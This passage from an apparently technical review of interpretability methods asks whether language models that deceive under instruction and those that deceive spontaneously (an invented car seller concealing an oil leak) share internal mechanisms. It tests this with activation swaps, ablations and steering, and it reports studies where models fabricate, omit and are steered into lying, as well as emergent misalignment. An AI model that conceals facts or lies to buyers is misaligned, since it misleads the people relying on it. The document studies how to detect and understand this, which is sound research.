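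They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Networks seem to encode some variables non-linearly, and a linear map can miss those. But once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In the car sale, a linear swap could fail because the sellers share a switch that is encoded non-linearly. If a swap succeeded only with a very flexible map, it would be almost no evidence of a shared switch.

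Testing the map on new cases restores some of a successful swap's value as evidence. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the learned map failed on the new names. There is no reason to expect a map that has memorized which inputs go with which answers to work on new inputs. Freezing a map learned from instructed runs and applying it to spontaneous ones is a harder version of this test, because the trucks, the faults and the reason for lying are all new. The researcher should also fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If the map succeeds there too, its success in the trained network is not evidence of a switch.

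### A route that ordinary runs do not use

Even a linear map can produce the right answer in the wrong way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons. The network copies its input x to neurons 1 and 3, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so it always equals x:

h = x · (1, 0, 1),  y = (0, 2, 1) · h

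Neuron 3 varies with the input and affects the output. Neuron 1 also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but no input activates it.

Suppose the base run has x = 1, the source run has x = 5, and we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no neuron 3 component. The runs differ by 4 in neuron 1 and by 0 in neuron 2, so they differ by 4/√2 along this direction. The swap therefore adds 2 to both neuron 1 and neuron 2 in the base run.

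| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source run | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps make the network output 5, but in the last row neuron 3 still holds the base run's value, and the change reaches the output through neuron 2. Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1 disconnected and neuron 2 dormant. That swap uses a difference in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one, creating a route that the network never uses by itself.

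Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Matthew and Robert. Earlier research had traced the choice of name to attention heads and found that a particular MLP block between them contributed little. Makelov's team used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this block that seemed to carry the order of the names, and another in the residual stream. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

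| Place | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, swapping one direction removed almost half of the preference, while swapping the whole block, including that direction, slightly strengthened it. The block reduces 3,072 internal numbers to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference.

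Testing on new examples does not prevent this failure. Makelov and colleagues had tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term and regard the effects as facts about the network's geometry. They argue that activations need not be confined to directions that later layers use, so a good explanation can also involve directions that those layers ignore.

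The main example is neuron 3. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect, so the test for illusions would reject the one neuron that carries the signal.

This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the swap again gives 5 and neuron 3 passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors reduce to it. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the normal route in a network this small.

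Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against some of the evidence from real models. The swap that reduced the preference by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues see as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often push the model toward the same answer, so a reduction of nearly half is large for one component. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer.

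Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the swap might separate them. They doubt this is common, partly because the effect doesn't depend on the block's weights. There is disagreement about whether to call the effect an "illusion", but either way, a swap that makes either seller lie through a dormant route doesn't show that ordinary lies use that route.

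### Effects larger than the network's own

The residual stream results contain another puzzle. One direction changed the model's preference by 140.7%, but the whole state, which includes that direction, changed it by only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each coordinate. For small changes, swapping along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

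e(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of swapping everything. Swapping one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping everything only if the others together move the answer the opposite way. Training that rewards a larger effect favors such a direction. For a single pair of runs, the best one lies halfway between Δ and w, even if neither the input nor the answer has a special connection to it.

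Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the size of the problem in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Swapping the entire last state before the output has the same effect as replacing the whole input. Swapping along directions trained with cross-entropy, a common objective that rewards the source's answer, had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times this full effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error with the full effect as its target, the median effect was within 3.0% of that target.

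They found the same problem inside the six smallest models. Swapping a direction learned with cross-entropy had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, swapping the learned direction changed the answer even though swapping the whole state didn't detectably shift it the same way. Most of these changes were small. Learned directions can also inflate IIA. At 8,800 of the 16,489 locations, swapping the learned direction produced the source's answer significantly more often than swapping the whole state did.

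The excess persisted on new test examples from the same templates but often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, which supports testing across conditions. Still, the transfer score divides one learned effect by another, and training may have inflated both. The researcher should report each learned effect alongside the effect of swapping the whole state.

An invented example shows how a learned direction could give a false result in the car sale. Suppose the network has two switches, M1 for instructed lies and M2 for spontaneous lies. M1 is one number in the network's state, and M2 is elsewhere in the state. Another number signals that something is at stake, but later layers ignore it. Compared with honest runs, instructed lies change the stakes number and M1 by (3, 1), and spontaneous lies change them by (3, 0). The researcher learns a direction from instructed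 runs and uses it to move states into an honest run.

| Direction learned from instructed runs | Change in M1 from an instructed lie | Change in M1 from a spontaneous lie |
|---|---|---|
| M1 itself, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Average lie minus average honest run, (0.95, 0.32) | 1 | 0.90 |
| Direction with the largest effect, (0.58, 0.81) | 2.08 | 1.42 |

A state from a spontaneous lie should leave M1 off, but swapping it in along the average difference turns M1 almost fully on, and using the direction with the largest effect pushes it past fully on. The honest seller would then lie, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the sellers share a switch. This would invalidate both earlier tests that assume a spontaneous lie won't make an honest seller lie if there are two switches.

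The remaining test moves an honest instructed state into a spontaneous lie to see whether the lie stops. This test is less likely to mislead, because turning off M1 shouldn't affect a lie that comes from M2. But if later layers add M1 and M2, the swap could make M1 negative and cancel M2.

Checking the size of the effect wouldn't reveal the error, because on instructed runs the average difference changes M1 by exactly as much as swapping the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their comparison measures how large an effect is, not whether the direction is the variable's. The error does show up here if we remove the part of the direction that later layers don't use, which leaves M1 itself, and then repeat the swap between conditions. The spontaneous lie no longer has any effect. Doing this in a language model requires some knowledge of which later components use the signal.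 Makelov and colleagues had that knowledge for their residual stream direction because earlier research had identified the heads that copy the name.

### The same attention heads with different codes

A component can also drive behavior in both conditions without representing the same variable in the same way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied how four models learn a relation, such as "opposite of", from examples in the prompt. It used seven relations and three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

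The researchers looked for two kinds of attention head. To find heads that drive the answer, they scrambled the examples so that the relation disappeared, then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. To find heads that represent the relation consistently, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, regardless of format. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model.

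The heads that drove the answer were sensitive to format. Their combined outputs for a single relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, even the three heads that ranked among the top ten in all three formats represented the same relation in nearly perpendicular directions.

Moving head outputs between formats still worked in some cases. In the same model, moving the most effective head's output from French prompts into English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41. The rise was 0.23 from multiple choice to open-ended English, but only 0.02 in the opposite direction. Nearly perpendicular outputs can evidently share some useful part. The 0.02 is hard to interpret without a ceiling for comparison, because a single head may have little effect on multiple-choice answers even when its output comes from another multiple-choice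 prompt.

The two sellers could likewise share a head that writes in a different direction in each condition, and patching within each condition would not reveal this. Opiełka and colleagues also give a reason for caution about heads that represent deception the same way in both conditions, since these heads might contribute little to producing the lie.

### What a failed swap shows

If swapping in a state from one seller has no effect on the other, the sellers may have separate mechanisms. Alternatively, the researcher may have chosen the wrong place for the swap, or the sellers may encode the same decision differently.

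The wrong place is the easiest explanation to check, since a low ceiling in either condition reveals it. Searching for a better place used to be slow, because each candidate needed its own learned subspace. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first swaps many candidate states without any learning, records how each swap changes the output, and matches these changes to the ones the causal model predicts. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2 2B, choosing places this way and learning subspaces only there was about 20 times faster than a full search, with similar accuracy. This makes it practical to search each condition separately. If the decision forms at layer 15 in one condition and layer 20 in the other, a swap at layer 15 will fail, but one at layer 20 may succeed, because the residual stream can carry the earlier decision forward.

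It is harder to tell whether the model makes two decisions or encodes one decision in two ways. Suppose that at layer 20, each seller's subspace works for that seller but not for the other. The researcher could learn a translation between the subspaces, but the problem of flexible maps applies here too, so success would be little evidence of a shared decision. If each subspace holds an on/off variable, some rule will always turn "on" in one into "on" in the other, even if the variables are unrelated.

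Looking for a later layer where the two codes converge is more informative. If a frozen subspace transfers there in both directions, before the network has computed its answer, the sellers share a variable from that layer onward. If no such layer exists, the variable claim is false, but the organization claim could still be true, because the two runs might go through the same steps in different codes.

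### When a swap is a necessary or a sufficient test

Swapping is a necessary test of the variable claim only if the experiment gives a shared variable a fair chance to show itself. That requires the following:

- At the chosen place, the decision to mislead exists in both conditions and has not yet combined with the answer.
- Each condition's own subspace works there on new scenarios, clearly better than a random one.
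- The map can express the encoding that the hypothesis proposes. A failed linear swap counts only against a shared linear variable.
- The base run contains nothing that would override the swapped state, such as an order to be honest.

If all of these hold and the swap still fails in both directions, the two conditions do not share that variable at that place.

Under these conditions, a successful swap is weaker evidence than a failed one, because hypotheses other than a single switch could also explain it. A swap comes close to a sufficient test when the researcher learns a small linear subspace in one condition, freezes it, and finds that swapping it both starts and stops lies in the other. The same must hold with the conditions reversed. The swap should turn "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes" as the causal model predicts, while states from honest runs and from the harmless game with reversed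 answers should have no such effect. The swap should also keep working after the researcher removes whatever later layers ignore, and its effect should not greatly exceed that of swapping the whole state.

A swap that meets all of these requirements still supports only the variable claim, not the component or organization claim. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports a match between the causal model and the network on the pairs tested, but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. For example, instructed and spontaneous denials of an oil leak might share a switch that plays no part when a model exaggerates a product's benefits.

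## Ablating in one condition what was found in the other

A swap tests what information a part of the network carries, while an ablation removes the part to test whether the network needs it. If the same attention heads produce both sellers' denials, removing the heads found in the instructed seller should also stop the spontaneous seller from denying the leak.

### What replaces a removed part

Later layers always receive some value from a head or neuron, so a researcher can only ablate it by replacing its output with a less informative value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a group of reference prompts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a different prompt.

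Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value. If a neuron normally varies between 5 and 7, later layers may respond strangely to a zero. Replacing the neuron's value with an average usually keeps it closer to the normal range. A value resampled from another prompt is one the network does produce, but it brings in information from that prompt.

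Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these replacements on one scale. They worked with pairs of true and false statements, but the scale also fits a lie and its honest control. If a neuron's value is a_lie in one run and a_honest in the other, and m is the midpoint, then replacing the neuron's value with v in the lying run is a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a_honest − a_lie)

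A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its lying value, −1 gives it its honest value, and 0 sets it midway between them, which removes the difference between lying and honesty. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 in an instructed lie and 2 in its honest control, and 3 in a spontaneous lie and −1 in its honest control. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the instructed seller but only −0.5 for the spontaneous one. If the spontaneous seller still lies, the smaller dose may be the reason. Giving the neuron its honest value in each condition makes both doses −1.

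To remove a direction r of length 1 from an activation vector x, the researcher subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x' = x − (x · r)r

For x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), x · r is 2, so ablation gives x' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Later layers can add that component back, so researchers often repeat the removal at every layer. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along r.

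A random direction is a weak control here because removing it changes almost nothing. In d dimensions, it accounts on average for only 1/d of an activation's squared length, or about 0.05% when d is 2,048. As with cosines, a better control is a direction unrelated to deception, in this case one along which the activations are as large as they are along the deception direction.

### Two sets of parts and two conditions

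In the full design, the researcher finds one set of model parts in each condition and ablates each set in both conditions. The researcher also tests the model's general ability and its honest answers about the truck, to see what else the ablation damages. The numbers below are invented.

| Parts removed | Instructed seller conceals | Spontaneous seller conceals | Honest seller answers correctly | General test score |
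|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Random parts, same number and types | 85% | 38% | 93% | 68% |
| Parts found in instructed lies | 25% | 14% | 62% | 55% |
| Parts found in spontaneous lies | 67% | 8% | 92% | 67% |

Removing the instructed parts lowers spontaneous concealment by 26 points, compared with 32 for the spontaneous parts and 2 for random ones. The transfer score is (26 − 2) / (32 − 2) = 0.8. In the other direction it is (23 − 5) / (65 − 5) = 0.3.

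The lower score is better evidence that the two kinds of deception share parts. Removing the instructed parts lowers the honest seller's accuracy by 34 points, so the spontaneous seller may have stopped concealing the leak because it could no longer find the leak in the list of faults. Removing the spontaneous parts lowers the honest seller's accuracy by only 4 points, about the same as removing random parts, but it lowers instructed concealment by 18 points more than random removal does.

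The researcher should also record how often the ablated seller actually discloses the leak, and count incoherent replies separately.

### What a dissociation shows

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer how the mind is organized from brain damage. In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the opposite pattern. For example, the patient K.F. could repeat only a couple of digits but could form lasting memories, while H.M. could repeat digits but formed almost no new lasting memories.

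In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice explains why a single dissociation is weak evidence of separate systems. Both tasks may need the same resource, and the harder task may need more of it. A patient who has lost some of that resource will then fail the harder task and pass the easier one.

Robustness can differ between the two sellers in the same way. Suppose both deny the leak whenever a shared signal exceeds 5. The order raises the signal to 10, while the sales goal raises it to 6. An ablation that lowers the signal by 3 leaves the instructed seller at 7, so it still lies, and the spontaneous seller at 3, so it becomes honest. The ablation appears to affect only spontaneous lies, although both kinds depend on the same signal. Lowering the signal by 6 would stop both. Repeating the test with ablations of several strengths, or with a milder order that produces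 lies about as often as the sales goal does, would show that the ablation can stop both kinds of lie.

A double dissociation is harder to explain by differences in task difficulty. Shallice recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task, to see whether one does worse than the other on the first task but better on the second. The invented table has this pattern. Removing the instructed parts reduces instructed lies more than removing the spontaneous parts does, and the reverse holds for spontaneous lies.

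John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that even this pattern can come from a single process if more of it helps with one task and hurts with the other. They proposed a stricter criterion, reversed association, in which results on the two tasks rise or fall together across some comparisons and move in opposite directions across others. In the table, removing the instructed parts lowers both concealment rates. Removing the spontaneous parts instead gives a higher instructed rate (67% rather than 25%) but a lower spontaneous rate (8% rather than 14%). If the 6-point difference is reliable, the three rows can't all be explained by a single quantity that always raises or always lowers a given rate.

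A double dissociation shows that some parts matter more to one kind of lie than to the other, but the two kinds may still have much in common. For example, if different heads feed a single "conceal" signal, removing heads can produce this result even though the variable claim is true.

### Circuits that damage every task

When an ablation impairs both kinds of deception, the removed parts may have nothing to do with deception. Li and Subramani tested how often a circuit found on one task is specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with Matthew and Robert, a multiple-choice task about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

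For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units by estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half the examples. They set these units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units of the same types from outside the circuit.

The important comparison was between a task's own circuit and the circuits of the other tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the loss of accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, then

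specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

They estimated importance in two ways, by the version of edge attribution patching described earlier and by relevance patching, which calculates the gradients differently.

| Units | Method | Median share of an example's units in the task circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Edge attribution | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
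| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Edge attribution | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing whole heads and MLP blocks therefore hurt a task almost as much when the circuit came from a different task. The size-matched control doesn't reveal this. With edge attribution, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced a task's accuracy by more than random removal did, and the extra loss averaged 56% of the original accuracy. But these parts were important to most of the tasks. With relevance patching the extra loss was only 11%, which left less room for a difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's.

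Li and Subramani found that the heads and MLP blocks in only one task's circuit were generally not especially important to that task. Addition was an exception. When they removed only the parts that addition did not share with a second task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

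Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features. In Gemma 2 2B, these behaved much like neurons. On the task with Matthew and Robert, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. The recurring features apparently encoded the sentence template, while the features that determined the name varied between examples. Similarly, features common to most instructed lies could encode the wording of the instruction and do little to produce the lie.

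These results make the circuit for an honest task, such as stating the truck's mileage, a useful control for ablation too. In the invented example, if removing this circuit lowers spontaneous concealment by 20 points and it replaces the random parts as the control, the score drops from 0.8 to (26 − 20) / (32 − 20) = 0.5. None of the tasks behind these results involved deception or long answers, and larger models may have more specialized parts, but researchers should test this rather than assume it.

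### Two pathways that each suffice

Ablation can also miss parts that both conditions share. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1:

A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B

When X is 1, setting A to zero leaves B at 1, so Y is still 1. Setting B to zero leaves A at 1, with the same result. Each part is a cause of the output, but removing either one alone doesn't change it. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

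Now let X be the decision to mislead and Y the lie. The table compares three possible networks.

| Removed | Both sellers use A and B | Instructed seller uses both, spontaneous seller uses only A | Instructed seller uses only B, spontaneous seller uses only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both lie | Both lie | Both lie |
| A | Both lie | Only the instructed seller lies | Only the instructed seller lies |
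| B | Both lie | Both lie | Only the spontaneous seller lies |
| A and B | Neither lies | Neither lies | Neither lies |

In the left-hand network, the sellers share every part, but removing one part at a time has no effect in either condition. In the middle network, removing A produces a single dissociation even though the instructed seller has everything the spontaneous seller uses. Only removing B distinguishes this network from the one on the right, where the sellers share neither pathway.

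Looking for the smallest circuit that works doesn't help, because A alone and B alone explain the original output equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends setting single parts to other values as well. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which shows that A can produce that output. Setting B to 1 instead shows the same for B. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which parts duplicate each other.

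### Backups and brakes

Language models contain something like this redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer during factual recall caused another to contribute more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

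Some of the compensation doesn't depend on other heads. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for 30% of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% in the cases they checked.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a simple ablation can miss. In GPT-2 small, three heads play a large part in producing the right name in the task with Matthew and Robert. Removing all three changed the model's preference for that name by only 0.28 from its original value of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

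Their method finds backup heads by measuring each head's importance before and after removing the main heads, then ranking heads by the increase. It ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC fell to about 0.40 when they removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

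Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account of what happens, in which the apparent backup is active all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose to these neurons and measured how much other parts contributed to the right verdict:

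E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what a part contributes when the main neurons carry no information about the verdict, and γ is its response to them. Of the 81 parts that the intervention could reach, 68 responded reliably. γ was negative for 52 of these, meaning they normally counteracted the main neurons. Removing the main neurons' signal also removed this opposition. The researchers had selected parts linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ for other parts.

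The two accounts can be reconciled. If "own" is 2 and γ is −2, a part contributes 2 − 2 = 0 in the intact model, where λ is 1, and 2 in the ablated model, where λ is 0. An investigator who compared only these two cases would see what looks like a dormant backup switching on. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the formula, and all seven worked against the main signal.

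For the two sellers, compensation matters most if it differs between conditions. A head might seem essential to spontaneous lies and irrelevant to instructed ones only because the instructed seller has a backup. The researcher should search for backups separately in each condition and then remove them along with the main parts. The researcher could instead hold the suspected backups at their values from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues did this after removing the main heads, the preference for the right name dropped sharply.

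### Ablations tried so far

No published study appears to have removed a direction found in instructed deception and measured the effect on spontaneous deception, or the reverse. Luikham compared the two conditions by adding and subtracting directions, which tests steering rather than ablation.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, did half of the corresponding experiment with attention heads. They told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in answer to factual questions and searched for heads whose removal made it truthful. Setting 12 of its 1,024 heads to zero reduced false answers to about the rate without an instruction to lie. With 20 heads removed, the model correctly identified Jeff Bezos as Amazon's founder instead of describing him as a line cook from New Orleans.

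The Bezos answer was longer than the one-word answers used to find the heads, but it was still an instructed lie. Huan and colleagues also studied a salesperson with an incentive to mislead, but there they steered the model instead of removing the heads. Their other ablations showed that around layers 11 and 12, the tokens just before the reply drew information from words such as "lie" in the prompt, and that blocking this connection disrupted the lying. Some of the 12 heads may therefore carry the instruction to lie. Removing those heads would stop an instructed lie but might not affect a salesperson who was never told to lie.

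Researchers have taken cross-condition ablation further in work on emergent misalignment, where training a model on harmful examples from one narrow field makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which ablating a direction from one such model removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models trained on other data. These models all came from the same original model, so they may have had similar directions from the start.

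*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found the opposite with Olmo 3.1 32B. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure computer code increased misalignment in a version trained on bad medical advice, while removing the medical version's own direction reduced it. This may be because removal sets the coordinate along the direction to zero. If the coordinate is negative in the second model, removal raises it, which could push the model toward the behavior the researcher wants to stop. The same could happen between the two sellers, so the researcher should check the coordinate's sign in each condition before removing the direction.

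*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a more consistent result for heads across three separately trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B. All three versions had three of their five top-ranked heads in common. Replacing the contributions of each version's top five heads with those from before the harmful training reduced misalignment more than doing the same for random heads. This replacement is sensible for lies acquired in training because an earlier version of the same model supplies the values. It isn't available for the two car sellers because their weights are identical.

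### When cross-condition ablation is necessary

Cross-condition ablation is a necessary test of the component claim when three requirements are met. The researcher must have found every part that can produce the lie, including backups; removing those parts must reliably stop lies in the condition where they were found; and the doses must be comparable across conditions. If the two conditions share these parts, removing them must then stop the other condition's lies too. If the researcher has missed some parts, surviving lies are little evidence against the claim, as the network with two shared pathways shows.

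The variable claim can be true even if it fails a test that removes heads, because different heads can write the same signal. If a direction holds the entire signal at the chosen place, the claim must pass a test that removes that direction. But if the network also encodes the decision along a second direction, both sellers may keep lying after the first is removed.

An ablation can stop a lie by breaking anything the lie depends on, so passing this test is not enough to show that the two conditions share a mechanism for deception. Both sellers also have to understand the question, find the leak in the list of faults and write a coherent answer. Ablating random sets of parts of the same size shows how much damage comes from losing parts in general, and ablating parts found in an honest task shows how much comes from losing parts that most answers need.

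Some of the honest tasks should be about as demanding as lying. Two candidates are the harmless game with reversed answers and the viewpoint task from Yang and colleagues, both of which require the model to transform what it represents before answering. If removing the shared parts makes both sellers disclose the leak but leaves these abilities intact, the parts are probably involved more in deception than in general competence. They could still carry different information in each condition, because ablating them doesn't reveal what information they carried.

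## Steering one kind of deception with directions from the other

Ablation removes a direction from a network's activations, while steering can add one, so steering can cause lies as well as prevent them. If the same direction controls whether each seller conceals the leak, then adding a direction computed from the instructed seller's lies should make the spontaneous seller less honest, and subtracting it should make that seller more honest.

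### Building a direction and adding it

The usual recipe starts with a difference of averages at one layer:

v = average activation on deceptive responses − average activation on honest responses

The researcher divides v by its length to get the unit vector v̂, then adds c·v̂ to the activation h while the model generates its answer. A positive c pushes the model toward deception, and a negative c pushes it toward honesty.

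The activations can come from the last token of the prompt or from the tokens of the reply. Merrill and Srivastava average the activations over the sentence in which the model commits to deceiving, then add the resulting vectors only at selected attention heads.

The coefficient c is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are. Al Zami and colleagues add c‖h‖v̂, where ‖h‖ is the activation's length, so a c of 0.3 adds a push of 30% of that length. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instead multiply v̂ by the gap between the honest and dishonest averages along it. If the honest runs average 5 and the dishonest ones 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 3. On this scale, any coefficient above 1 pushes the activations by more than the ordinary difference between lying and honesty.

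To choose a layer and a strength, Herbster and colleagues tried several strengths at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B. They picked the setting that made the model most honest, out of those where its text stayed at least 90% as coherent as when it was prompted to be honest instead. As with swaps, a researcher who compares two conditions should choose the layer and strength for each direction in the condition it came from.

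### Random directions and coherent answers

Steering with almost any direction can change what a model writes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The effect of one random direction doesn't reliably predict the effects of others, so a steering study needs to test several random directions.

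As with cosines and ablations, random directions can be too weak a control, even in large numbers. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy and compared the result with three kinds of control, using 320 directions of each. It adjusted the length of each vector until the vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, because a network may respond strongly to one vector and hardly at all to another of equal length.

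The real direction had an effect of 4.23 on the paper's scale, while 95% of purely random directions had effects below 2.35. But that threshold rose to 3.84 when the control directions were mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. A third control randomly reversed the labels within pairs of examples, but a quarter of its directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one, so the control often contained much of the direction it was supposed to exclude.

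*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) counts steering as successful only if the behavior changes as intended and the response remains coherent.

Two further checks are specific to deception. A model steered into a false answer may no longer be able to recall the truth, so the researcher should ask for the fact separately. In a small experiment by Al Zami and colleagues, a steered model denied knowing something in 70% of its answers, up from 5% without steering, but still gave the right answers on a separate test. The researcher should also test a seller steered toward honesty on a truck with no leak. If it still reports a leak, the vector is making it report bad news whether or not it is true.

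### Luikham's experiment in both directions

Luikham makes the most direct comparison so far, using Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both the instructed and spontaneous conditions. Each system prompt states a fact, and the user then asks about it. The instructed prompts also define several kinds of deception and instruct the model to be honest, fabricate or omit, while the spontaneous prompts add only an incentive.

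A probe trained on spontaneous responses classified instructed ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.980, compared with 1.000 for a probe trained on instructed responses. On spontaneous responses, the probe trained on instructed ones scored 0.893, compared with 0.934 for the probe trained on spontaneous ones. With chance at 0.5, the transfer scores are 0.96 from spontaneous to instructed and 0.91 from instructed to spontaneous. The second score is somewhat inflated because Luikham reports the combination of token positions that worked best.

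Transfer was much worse when the probes also had to identify the kind of deception. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but those trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified all instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

Luikham also compared the directions at layer 35. Over the response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, where chance is about 0.011. At the last token of the prompt, the similarity was only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

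To steer the model, Luikham added normalized vectors at every token and at each layer from 19 to 32. Because the residual stream carries each addition forward, the effects of adding vectors at these 14 layers can accumulate. Vectors taken from the last prompt token worked best, at a strength of 1. GPT-4.1 mini scored each response from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission.

| Prompt and goal | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Six random directions | Transfer score |
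|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only, reduce fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 | 1.6 |
| Incentive only, reduce omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 | 0.91 |
| Incentive only, induce fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 | 1.97 |
| Incentive only, induce omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 | 0.72 |
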